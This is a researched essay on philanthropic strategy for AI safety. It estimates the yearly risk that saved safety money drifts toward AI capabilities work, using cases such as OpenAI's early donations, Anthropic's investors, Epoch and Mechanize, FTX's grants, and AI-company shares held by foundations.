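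Another participant answered by comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With these numbers (own calculation), $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of success. The same sum raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that can already afford 100 draws, and makes almost no difference for a lab with $1 billion, which would almost certainly succeed anyway. The effect of the $30 million therefore depends on how much of the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI could have called on. Since it received so little of that sum, the middle case may be the closest.

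The first commenter rejected this account entirely. They had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen investors fund it on a good story and a series of small milestones, without a dramatic success. That seems a fair description of how startups raise money, but it doesn't show that $10 million a year had no effect on what OpenAI's researchers could try.

### Anthropic's first investors

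Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, describing it as an AI safety and research company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety, led its first investment round of $124 million that May. Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, led the second round of $580 million in April 2022, and his own companies supplied about $500 million of it.

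All of this money was invested in return for shares, but it belongs in this record because the investors were also funding AI safety work, and Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had both said they would give away most of their wealth. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI while Good Ventures was helping to fund it, so some of the experience and connections the 2017 grant paid for went to Anthropic. The two cases are therefore not independent.

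Critics say Dario Amodei led Anthropic's early backers to expect that the company would build strong models for safety research but release a model only after a competitor had released an equally good one, to avoid speeding up the race. Moskovitz took this as a commitment, and the critics report that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive and early investor, did too. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, and its later models have routinely done the same. The critics also cite a 2023 statement in which Anthropic undertook to act as if alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise, and to sound the alarm if alignment proved that hard. They say they have found no description of what would lead the company to sound the alarm.

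Some Anthropic employees have answered that holding back was never an explicit commitment, only something the company was trying to do for a while. That is plausible, since a backer can easily hear a promise when a founder is only describing this year's strategy. But it leaves the backer in a poor position, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and no public written record of what was agreed.

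The larger defense of Anthropic is the argument in its 2023 statement that some of the worst dangers may only appear in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques only work on large models. On this argument, a safety lab far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. There is also some evidence that the company showed restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for research without releasing it to the public.

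Whether this counts as capture depends on what kind of company the backers thought they were funding. Backers who wanted a careful developer among the leaders got one, and k may be negative for them. Backers who wanted the company to stay one step behind the leaders got that only until about March 2024. Moskovitz seems to have been closer to the second group, judging by what he understood the plan to be. Neither I nor anyone else who wasn't part of those conversations can settle the question.

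### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that collects data on AI progress, forecasts its course and designs tests of what models can do. Safety funders paid for much of this work because they wanted to know how fast AI was moving. Epoch has never built frontier models, but AI companies can use the same information, and OpenAI paid for one of Epoch's mathematics tests.

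In April 2025 Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and fellow Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, and aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that Mechanize's website measured the potential market by adding up the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another critic took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier work all along.

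Barnett denied this. He said he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He also said that Mechanize had its own investors, had no financial link to Epoch, and did not plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier job. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary never mentioned slowing AI. He thought it absurd that working for a grant-funded organization should bind a person to the funder's opinions forever.

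He seems to have been right about the purpose of the grants. One critic, who had written that the funders wanted to slow AI, corrected this to say that they wanted to understand capability trends to make AI safer. Nobody produced evidence that Mechanize was using Epoch's tools, although another critic noticed that the word "meaningful" didn't rule out some use.

Better versions of the complaint don't depend on anyone having broken a promise. Government officials often have to wait before taking certain jobs in the industry they dealt with, and one commenter imagined a young lawyer who trains for years at an environmental group and then goes straight to a timber company. Most people would think less of that lawyer without believing in any lifelong duty. Others worried that funders would lose trust. A forecasting institute does better work if it employs people who doubt that AI is dangerous,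 because they catch mistakes that believers miss. If the doubters then leave to sell training data to AI companies, funders will be slower to support any institute that hires doubters, which would hurt future grantees even if Barnett did nothing wrong.

Defenders said that Epoch had never been a safety organization and that the Mechanize founders had been open about their doubts, including on podcasts. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he co-founded it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and became more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. Telling drift from learning in such cases is an old problem. A funder who pays people to find out whether AI is dangerous has to accept that some may conclude it isn't.

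As with OpenAI, there is also the question of whether the money made a difference. An early investor in Mechanize, who gives to animal charities, said that the founders had no trouble raising money and that his investment only took the place of someone else's. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to the years of experience, paid for by safety funders, that made the founders attractive to investors.

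Epoch's largest known backer, Coefficient Giving, was evidently not put off by the loss of three researchers to Mechanize. In 2026 it renewed its support with $68 million, more than double what it had given in the previous four years. Most of what the earlier grants paid for stayed at Epoch, which is using the new money to roughly triple its capacity. The renewal is not an endorsement of Mechanize, and the funder may simply think Epoch's data are worth having whatever its alumni do. Still, it suggests that the funder, which had the most reason to feel betrayed, considered the loss tolerable.

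The most important detail for timing is that Epoch, in February 2023, was asking for enough money to last until September 2025. A commenter pointed out that donors might have given because of views that people there no longer held by the time Epoch spent the money, and asked whether it should return or regrant what remained. Epoch's cash flows aren't public, so it is unclear whether opinions there changed while part of an early grant was still unspent.

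### FTX's promised grants

Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and spoke of giving away as much as $1 billion that year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to several causes, prominently including AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that the company had been spending its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Some organizations had already hired people in expectation of grants that never came.

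FTX's bankruptcy estate asked grantees to return money they had already received, and Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million. Granting money early offered only partial protection, because a court could undo the grant.

None of these lost grants paid for more powerful AI, so k was 0 for a safety donor. In the terms used earlier, the losses were closest to expropriation, though of an unusual kind, because the money had belonged to FTX's customers and the courts were trying to return it to them.

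Anthropic received Sam Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment by the spring of 2022 and kept the money. The FTX estate inherited the shares and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to creditors. The largest AI-related sum to leave FTX therefore went to a frontier company, and it was about three times what the Future Fund had promised to all its causes together.

### Saved or already spent?

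| Money | Sum | Purpose stated at the time | Where the money was when things changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donations to OpenAI, from 2015 | About $135 million | Safe AI that benefits everyone | With OpenAI, and largely spent |
| The 2017 grant to OpenAI (part of the above) | $30 million | A say in OpenAI's safety and governance | With OpenAI; the for-profit arm came as the third year began |
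| First two rounds at Anthropic, 2021–22 | $704 million | Safety research on frontier models | With Anthropic |
| Coefficient Giving's earlier support for Epoch | Under $34 million | Understanding where AI is heading | With Epoch, and mostly spent |
| FTX Future Fund commitments, 2022 | About $160 million | Several causes, including AI safety | Partly unpaid |

In all three disputed cases, the possible capture came after the money had been handed over, by donors to OpenAI and Epoch and by investors to Anthropic. None involved money that a donor was still holding back for safety work. The only fund that failed while waiting to be spent was FTX's, and it failed because of fraud.

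Anthropic is hard to classify because it could also be counted as the one case of saved money going into capabilities work. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had promised to give their wealth away, and before doing so they invested some of it in Anthropic, which paid for frontier models. They chose that investment themselves, without any lawsuit or takeover. (Savings that are already held as shares in AI companies are a larger subject.) Counted this way, two cases followed a grant and one happened while donors were waiting to give, and all three are disputed.

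Either count is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems, because there was hardly any saved AI-safety money to capture when these cases began. In 2017, a single $30 million grant could exceed all of Open Philanthropy's other grants in the area, and the main fortune that could fund the field later belonged to one couple. They have held that money for well over a decade, and apart from the Anthropic investment, it has mostly remained available for philanthropy. Nobody lists this as a case because it has been uneventful, and it is only one example of waiting.

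Capture would also be much harder to see if it happened while a donor was waiting to give. When a grantee changes course, critics can compare the grant announcement with the launch of the new company. If a rich person plans to fund safety but comes to view an AI company more favorably over the years and gives nothing, there is no announcement to compare, and people would have to know about the plan to notice the change.

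OpenAI and Anthropic were already developing AI systems when they received safety money, so a donor can learn little from them about the danger of funding a group that does no such work. Epoch is the only case that bears on that danger, and there three people left for capabilities work but the organization itself did not move into it. I would call this grantee drift, meaning that someone paid with safety money later turned to capabilities work. Most of the record is about grantee drift, which is a different quantity from the hazard, h.

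### The cases nobody remembers

To turn a count of captures into a rate, we need to know how many recipients of safety money there were and how long each was observed. Three captures among 30 recipients, each observed for five years, would be a rate of 2% a year. Among 300 recipients, the rate would be 0.2% (own illustration). We can count captures from the famous cases, but not the total number of recipients, because a policy institute that takes a grant and writes policy papers for five years gets little press coverage.

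The count of three may also be wrong. A researcher who learned the field on a safety grant and quietly joined a capabilities team would count as grantee drift, but probably nobody recorded the move. Startups that failed are probably missing too. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they succeeded, so the list overrepresents cases where capture, if that is the right word, did the most to advance AI. A donor who estimated the average harm factor from these cases would get a figure that is much too high.

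Counting dollars gives a different answer from counting recipients. By Hoffman's tally, OpenAI was one of several grantees but received more than half of the money that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by early 2017. The $30 million OpenAI received is about 2% of the more than $1.5 billion that Coefficient Giving has committed or is on track to commit to technical AI safety, security and field-building from 2024 through 2026. These percentages show how much the answer depends on the years chosen, but neither measures the hazard.

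The cases also overlap too much to treat as three independent trials. Moskovitz funded OpenAI through Good Ventures, Anthropic through his own investment, and Epoch through Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and according to one of Mechanize's defenders, the company mostly sells training environments to Anthropic. With a different main funder, who had other friends and a stricter view of what to support, there might have been different cases or none.

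The last difficulty is the delay between safety funding and any turn to capabilities work. OpenAI's for-profit arm appeared two years after the 2017 grant. Claude 3 Opus came nearly three years after Anthropic's first investment round, and Mechanize about three years after the founding of Epoch. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 and 2026 total more than $1.3 billion, around eight times what it committed in 2024. If some recipients of that money turn to capabilities work, and take as long as the earlier ones did, most of them won't do so until 2028 or later.

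## How large is the yearly risk, and does it grow as AI becomes more lucrative?

Published estimates of the yearly risk that saved money will be lost or diverted from its purpose range from 0.05% to more than 10%. Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.5% becomes a 2.5% chance of losing the money, and a yearly risk of 10% becomes a 41% chance. A funder earning 5% a year would hardly be affected by the 0.5% risk but should spend immediately if the risk is 10%. The estimates come from work on perpetual foundations, stock markets and ordinary donors, so an AI-safety funder needs to check what counts as a failure in each.

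### Estimates for institutions, investors and donors

The most quoted estimate is Philip Trammell's, about half a percent a year for value drift and expropriation together. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he had taken a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions founded in the past thousand years, most of them in the past few hundred. He included only those that were explicitly meant to last and had fairly well-defined values. They tended to run for something like 200 years before he would say they had drifted, which gives the half-percent rate. He called the estimate very tentative and had not written up the survey.

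Medieval religious orders were among his examples. Orders that began with serious vows of poverty often had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then broke away to restore the simple life, but the money donors had given to the first monks stayed with the original order.

Trammell left out family trusts, which have done badly, because he thought a large modern philanthropy would not resemble one. That assumption is debatable for AI safety, where one couple supplies most of the largest funder's money. Historical data also overrepresent institutions that lasted, since a monastery that lost its land after ten years probably left few records. And an average life of 200 years doesn't show how much of the risk falls in the first five.

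The usual evidence on expropriation is the record of investment returns that the economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton compiled for 23 major countries. Between 1900 and 2018, investors in two of them, Russia and China, lost everything in a nationwide seizure after a revolution. Two seizures in 23 countries over 118 years is about 0.07% per country per year, or 0.05% if larger markets count for more. Neither country was rich at the time, so the risk for a fund in the United States may be lower still. Market returns don't show seizures aimed at particular owners. Doubling the weighted rate to 0.1% allows for some of these, but the size of that adjustment is a guess.

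That record also leaves out smaller losses, such as those from the FTX bankruptcy estate's demands on grantees or from a new tax. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What is more urgent than today* describes a "groundswell" of questions from family donors in the first months of President Trump's second term, when Congress was considering a much higher tax on foundations' investment income. Many of the donors wondered whether to give faster.

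Estimates for individual donors are far higher, and most come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. About 1,500 people took the movement's 2014 survey, and 885 respondents to the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. That suggests about 60% were still involved four years later, a loss of 12% a year. One member found that 17 of 38 donors he knew were still giving at their original level after five years, a loss of about 15% a year. People usually round these results to 10%.

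That may be too pessimistic about the most committed. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) counted about 10 of the 69 people on the guest list of a 2014 retreat as having dropped out after six years, including one of the 24 speakers. He guessed overall that 10% of the most engaged few hundred people would lose interest or leave within five years, or about 2% a year. For those who had signed a giving pledge but were otherwise little involved, he guessed 40%, or about 10% a year. He expected people who had stayed for five years to be less likely to leave in the next five. He also warned that past retention might look too good because the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, as it did two years later when FTX collapsed.

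The newest figures are worse. Giving What We Can, the charity that runs the best-known pledge (10% of income until retirement), reported in 2025 that only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations with it five years after signing. If everybody else had stopped giving, the loss would be 21% a year. But pledgers don't have to record their gifts, and about 40% don't do so even in their first year. From that first year on, the share recording falls by about 13% to 16% a year (own calculation). The charity surveyed people who don't record and found no meaningful sign that most of them were giving. In its full evaluation, it estimates that unrecorded gifts add only about 14% to the recorded total.

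Those who keep giving give about as much as before, so the decline comes mostly from people who stop. This resembles the sudden seizure in the Ramsey model for a donor who relies on one person's future generosity, while a charity that relies on thousands of pledgers loses donations gradually.

| Who holds the money | Loss per year | Evidence | What counts as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors in 23 countries | 0.05% to 0.1% | Market returns, 1900–2018, and a guess | Seizure of the holder's assets |
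| Institutions meant to last | 0.5% | Trammell's cursory look | Drift or expropriation |
| Very engaged individuals | 2% | Todd's guess from small samples | Leaving, or becoming less involved |
| Pledgers who are little involved otherwise | 10% | Todd's guess | The same |
| Pledgers in general | 13% to 16% | Giving What We Can's records | No recorded gift |

Trammell argues that uncertainty about the yearly rate favors saving, because most of the value lies in the cases where the true rate is low. This argument holds over long periods. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the money has a 40% chance of surviving thirty years, compared with 21% if the rate is certainly 5%. Over five years, the chances are 79% and 77% (own calculation). The argument therefore gives little support to saving for AI safety over a few years.

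### Why these rates don't measure capture

Nearly all the failures behind these figures harm only the intended beneficiaries. If a lapsed pledger buys a bigger house, for example, the harm factor, k, is zero. Capture requires a holder to drift toward capabilities work, and none of the estimates show where the money went.

A funder can still use them by guessing what share of drifting money would end up in frontier AI. If the funder puts total losses from all causes at 5% a year and thinks a tenth of that would be capture, with k = 3, waiting is worthwhile only if the return exceeds 6.5%. Of that, 5 points cover the lost money and 1.5 points cover the damage done by the captured part (own derivation, extending the rule for waiting). Ordinary loss accounts for most of the total even with a high harm factor, so funders who worry only about capture may be overlooking the larger part of the danger.

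The surveys could also miss capture altogether. Todd told a reader that all six of his data sets would count people as still involved if they took a job outside effective altruist organizations to do good and were not horribly misguided. A donor who joins a frontier company in the belief that it is the safest, and uses the family foundation's money to support it, could therefore appear in the data as a success. The people most exposed to capture are often the most engaged, who also drop out least.

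Legal vehicles affect some of these risks more than others. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle 2016) describes donor-advised funds, accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. The donor stays in control in practice, since a sponsor that ignored advice would lose customers, but the money can go only to charities. Such a fund stops a donor from spending the money on a yacht, but it would not have stopped a grant to OpenAI in 2016, because OpenAI was a charity.

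### The Ford and Olin foundations

The most famous, though still disputed, example of a foundation drifting from its founders is the Ford Foundation. Henry Ford II joined the board in 1936, became president when his father died, and resigned as a trustee at the end of 1976. His resignation letter, which Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes at length, called the foundation a "creature of capitalism" and urged the trustees to think about what it owed to the system that had paid for it. In an interview three years earlier, he had blamed himself, saying, "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board."

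Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, denies that this was drift, arguing that the founders never wrote down what the money was for, so there was no intention to depart from. Ford appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission, and he played a leading part in choosing its senior officers. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, replied with the case of the Henry Ford Hospital. When Ford asked the foundation to help the hospital, its president, McGeorge Bundy, answered that hospitals were not part of the program. A trustee changed Bundy's mind, and the foundation gave the hospital $100 million but warned that there would be no more.

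Both accounts can be true. The Ford family had some reason to feel that it had lost control of the money, even though nobody had broken a rule. A first-person account from the foundation's side in Fortune (2024) acknowledges that the long estrangement hurt the foundation's reputation and left some of the family feeling alienated from its legacy. Donors whose only written instruction is "to reduce risk from AI" are in much the same position as the Fords.

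Henry Ford II thought the Ford Foundation had become too unsympathetic to the kind of business that made its fortune. AI-safety donors fear capture in the opposite direction, where the people running a fund meant to restrain an industry come to favor it. The mechanism may be the same, since trustees and staff pick up the opinions of the people around them. Conservative critics thought the people around the Ford Foundation leaned left, while many of the people around an AI-safety fund work at AI companies.

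Ford's resignation also influenced John M. Olin, a munitions and chemicals executive. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider’s Guide to Spend Down*, he reasoned that if a foundation could drift from its family's control while a family member still sat on its board, his own certainly could after his death. He told his trustees to spend everything. He wanted the foundation gone within 25 years of his death, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*, and was also worried about government regulation and influenced by Julius Rosenwald, an earlier philanthropist who believed in spending within a generation. Olin put no closing date in the foundation's documents and relied on telling staff and trustees what he wanted, according to Sommerfeld (2001), *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*. In 2001, 19 years after his death, the foundation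 was preparing to close and was still funding the conservative causes he had chosen.

Olin's plan worked, but it is hard to know why. He had picked the trustees himself, and they might have kept to his aims without a deadline. The time limit mattered mainly because it kept the money from passing to successors he hadn't met. If someone saves for AI safety over five years, the same people will probably be in charge at the end. The greater risk is that their aims will change, and Olin's method offers less protection against that.

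The two foundations are not enough to estimate a yearly rate. Fleishman says that many of the largest American foundations have kept to their donors' aims for more than a century, and his opponents list ones that haven't, but neither side counts how many foundations there were or how long each was at risk. The Ford case suggests that the risk is not spread evenly over the years. By Henry Ford II's own account, control shifted when the board added new members. For a holder of safety money, similar moments might be a merger, the arrival of new trustees, or a trustee's move to a frontier company.

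### What more valuable AI companies do to the hazard

These rates all describe holders with no special reason to favor AI companies, but many holders now have such a reason. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets tied to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, more than 200 times what the AI-safety field will spend in 2026. It warns that the figure depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

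Many of these future donors hold AI shares that, as Manifund notes, they can't easily sell. Suppose a donor with $1 billion of such shares is considering funding a campaign for slower releases. If the campaign succeeds and the shares fall 10% as a result, the donor loses $100 million on top of the grant (own illustration). Even a sincere donor in that position might give the arguments against the campaign a little too much weight.

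Staff face a smaller version of the same pressure. A researcher who earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and could earn $1 million at a frontier company gives up $4 million over five years by staying (own illustration). Such offers matter for saved money too, because safety funds and AI companies draw on the same small group of experts. Some researchers who left the largest laboratories have raised around $1 billion to start new ones.

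A larger fund also attracts more people who want to control it, a concern Robert Wiblin raised in the interview with Trammell. When OpenAI's nonprofit oversaw a laboratory that ran on donations, outsiders had little to gain from influencing its board. By late 2025 the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion.

The evidence for a rising hazard is still indirect, since none of the measured rates varies with the price of AI shares. Todd expected the hazard to fall for people, because better pay and a more respectable reputation would keep them in the movement. He gave AI safety as an example of a subject that had come to seem much less weird. Higher pay at a nonprofit does make it easier to turn down a company. But respectability may draw people away, because frontier companies also hire more safety researchers once the subject is respectable.

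### Why the harm per dollar has probably fallen

Between 2015 and 2019, donations were a large part of OpenAI's budget. Open Philanthropy's $30 million alone was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it received in donations. Frontier companies now take in billions of dollars a quarter. Even at $1 billion a quarter, a company takes in $30 million in under three days and $135 million in under two weeks. Such a company has little need for donations, so it has little reason to pursue a safety fund's money, and receiving that money would hardly change its plans.

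The harm factor k has probably fallen by less than this comparison implies. It is the ratio of the damage done by a captured dollar to the good done by a safety dollar, and safety dollars have also become less scarce. If the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, and frontier spending has grown 300-fold while safety spending has grown 30-fold, k is a tenth of what it was (own illustration).

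A falling k can outweigh a rising h. Suppose the hazard doubles from 2% to 4% a year while k drops from 3 to 0.5. The return a funder needs to justify waiting, h × (1 + k), falls from 8% to 6%. This can't go on for long, because once k is close to zero, captured money is merely lost, and the required return rises about as much as the hazard does.

Dollars are also a poor measure of some things a company might want from a safety fund. Hoffman thinks the valuable part of the 2017 grant was the endorsement, and a company with plenty of cash may still want an endorsement, or the fund's staff, standing with regulators or shareholder votes. New laboratories are an exception too, since early money matters more to them.

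Public scrutiny should lower the yearly risk somewhat. The trial over OpenAI's founding donations and the outcry over Mechanize showed trustees and grantees that people would notice capture. Scrutiny helps less with money that a rich person only intends to give, because a change of mind is hard to see.

### A hazard that rises each year

Suppose one funder's yearly risk of capture rises from 1% to 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% over five years, while another's stays at 5%. Both have about a 23% chance of capture over the five years, so anyone who looked only at that total would give them the same advice.

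Under the rule for waiting, a funder with a 5% return and k = 0 should hold the money through any year in which the hazard is below 5%. The first funder should therefore hold through years one and two, would break even by waiting through year three, and should spend the money before year four, when the hazard reaches 7%. The second funder would only break even by waiting in every year. The table gives the expected value of a dollar held until the end of each year (own calculation).

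| Year | Rising hazard | Expected value, rising hazard | Expected value, constant 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1.040 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.059 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.056 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.031 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.985 | 0.988 |

The best time to spend is the end of year two, for a gain of about 6%. A funder who is a year late loses almost nothing, but one who waits until the end of year five is worse off than if they had spent everything on the first day. A rising hazard therefore limits how long a funder should wait, but it doesn't by itself justify spending everything today, because the early years are the safest.

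The deadline comes earlier if captured money does harm. With k = 1 or k = 3, the funder should hold for only one year, and with k = 5 there is no reason to wait. The deadline also comes earlier if delay makes the work less useful. If each year of delay reduces the work's value by 3%, the effective return is only 2%, and the funder should again wait at most one year.

Todd's data suggest the opposite pattern for individual donors, whose risk of dropping out seems to be highest in the early years. If the same percentages came in reverse, from 9% down to 1%, the chance of loss would again be 23%, but holding for any period up to five years would be worse than spending at once. A donor who has stayed committed for a decade is past the years of highest dropout risk, but the pull of AI wealth may only be starting. Estimating the yearly risk for a particular holder therefore requires adding a falling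 risk of dropping out to a rising risk from AI wealth.

Nobody knows in advance how the yearly risk will change, so a funder could choose warning signs, such as a trustee taking a job at a frontier company or a change in who appoints the board, and promise to spend the money within a year of any of them. The promise has to bind the holder of the money before they drift, since a holder who has already drifted won't think a warning sign has occurred. Such a rule would fit naturally into Forethought's proposal to give money irrevocably to independent foundations.

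The funder also needs the legal power to spend quickly. Galle found that agreements with donors bar most foundations from spending more than a small part of each gift in a year. In more than a dozen American states, the law presumes that managers have failed in their duty to such donors if they spend more than about 7% of the assets in a year. A foundation under those terms can't spend all its assets in year three, however high the hazard is. Fleishman reports, disapprovingly, that conservative groups urge donors to include a clause that lets trustees close the foundation, but this is good advice for a donor who expects the hazard to rise.

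Grantees may need time as well. Suppose a $100 million fund makes grants at the start of each year and has to be empty by the start of year four. If grantees can use only about $27 million a year, the fund needs four rounds, starting today (own calculation). Manifund thinks this is the normal case, because organizations need calendar time to find out what works and earn trust. It also doubts that donors can go from small grants to huge ones quickly and well. If AI workers let organizations grow faster, as Forethought expects, grantees might be able to use the whole $100 million in a single round in year three. But Forethought also lists attracting grifters as a danger of overspending, and a fund that left all its grants until the last year before its deadline would be an easy target.

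## What changes when the savings are shares in AI companies?

Most of the money that AI-safety groups hope to receive in the next few years consists of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who saves that money stays invested in frontier AI development. Four holdings make up most of it and are worth about $420 billion at recent prices (own calculation), although their holders have promised only a small part to safety.

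### Who can spend the money, and when

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that emerged from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with a stake in the company, has the largest savings. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By year's end it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

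The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and to limiting the dangers of AI, but it hasn't said when it will spend the money. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so that minimum doesn't apply. Its board decides what to spend, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. The foundation appoints the company's board, as Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

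Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its stock-market filing. The founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients, and any founder could legally back out. They are also subject to a lock-up, which bars insiders from selling shares for up to a year after the listing.

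The founders would lose very little control by giving the shares away. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions, and they keep it however few ordinary shares they have left. A separate trust elects the majority of the board.

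Thousands of people make the decisions about staff money. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees pledge shares to charity, and the company matches those gifts with more shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A lot of the money will probably then go into donor-advised funds, where it can stay indefinitely.

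The newest fund of this kind is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a foundation. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It contributed 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company. Until the board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides where the money goes and may sell, transfer or donate the shares, according to the passages of the filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Anthropic has promised to publish more about the governance in the coming months.

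| Pot | Value | Who decides | What it can pay for | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Its board, mostly directors of OpenAI | Charitable purposes | Now; no deadline |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder | Anything, because the pledge isn't binding | Mostly after the lock-up, by November 2027; no deadline |
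| Staff pledges and company match | About $70 billion at $87.64 a share | Each employee | Charities | Mostly from spring 2027; no deadline |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic's board | Broad public benefit, but not lobbying or political giving | No timetable yet |

None of the four is required to pay out anything in any given year. A funder who wanted to set a closing date, or to spend within a year of some warning sign, would have to write that rule into the arrangement now. None of the holders has announced such a rule.

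### New shares finance the company, and old ones mostly don't

A company receives money when it sells new shares, but not when investors later trade them. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the November offering came to nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. It plans to spend the money on general corporate purposes, including computing power. Anthropic gained nothing when the shares closed above the offer price, at $88.91, two days after the pricing. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the company receives nothing from shares that existing holders sell.

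A safety fund that bought $10 million of new shares in the offering gave Anthropic $10 million for frontier development. If the same fund bought shares from another investor the next day, that investor got the money. Similarly, Bankman-Fried's 2022 investment financed Anthropic, but the FTX bankruptcy estate's later sale of the same shares didn't.

Even buying new shares may change little if other investors would have bought them instead. Anthropic priced its offering above the range it had advertised, which suggests that others would have taken any one fund's allocation. A missing investor would have mattered more in Anthropic's first round, which was about a thousandth the size of the offering.

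Holding old shares helps the company a little, because demand for them supports the price at which it can later sell new ones. Suppose that buying $100 million of old shares adds $100 million to a market value of $1.5 trillion, a rise of less than 0.01%. If the company then sells $50 billion of new shares, it raises about $3.3 million more than it would have (own illustration), or about three cents for each dollar spent on old shares. A higher share price also makes it cheaper to pay staff in stock, which the example leaves out. Selling old shares would reduce the company's benefit by about the same small amount.

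The Public Benefit Fund doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Anthropic accounts for the fund's shares as if they weren't outstanding, because a subsidiary holds them. If the fund sells shares, the cash goes to a company Anthropic owns, much as if Anthropic had issued new shares, and stays there until the fund makes a grant (own inference). If the fund instead donates the shares and the charity sells them, Anthropic never receives the cash. The board can do either. A donor worried about capture would prefer that the fund donate shares, or at least that it publish a rule that the proceeds can't return to the parent company.

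### An unselfish holder still has an interest

AI shares can sway a donor's judgment even without personal greed. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $1.7 billion (own calculation), more than all the grants it has approved in the past eight months. Even a director who cared only about curing diseases would have an honest reason to oppose a law that caused such a fall.

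According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. That was a sensible step, and the main donors behind the AI-safety field now have less to gain personally from Anthropic. But the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic thrives, so its grantmaking isn't as independent of the company as it would be if the money came from a grocery fortune.

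The shares in these cases give their safety-minded holders little influence over the companies, although influence is the usual defense for owning them. The Public Benefit Fund's shares have no votes on ordinary matters. The founders' control comes from their special share, and the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the board also comes from a special class of stock. The OpenAI Foundation could sell nearly all of its economic stake and still appoint OpenAI's directors. Influence is therefore a weak reason to keep the shares it could sell, and selling them would remove most of its conflict of interest.

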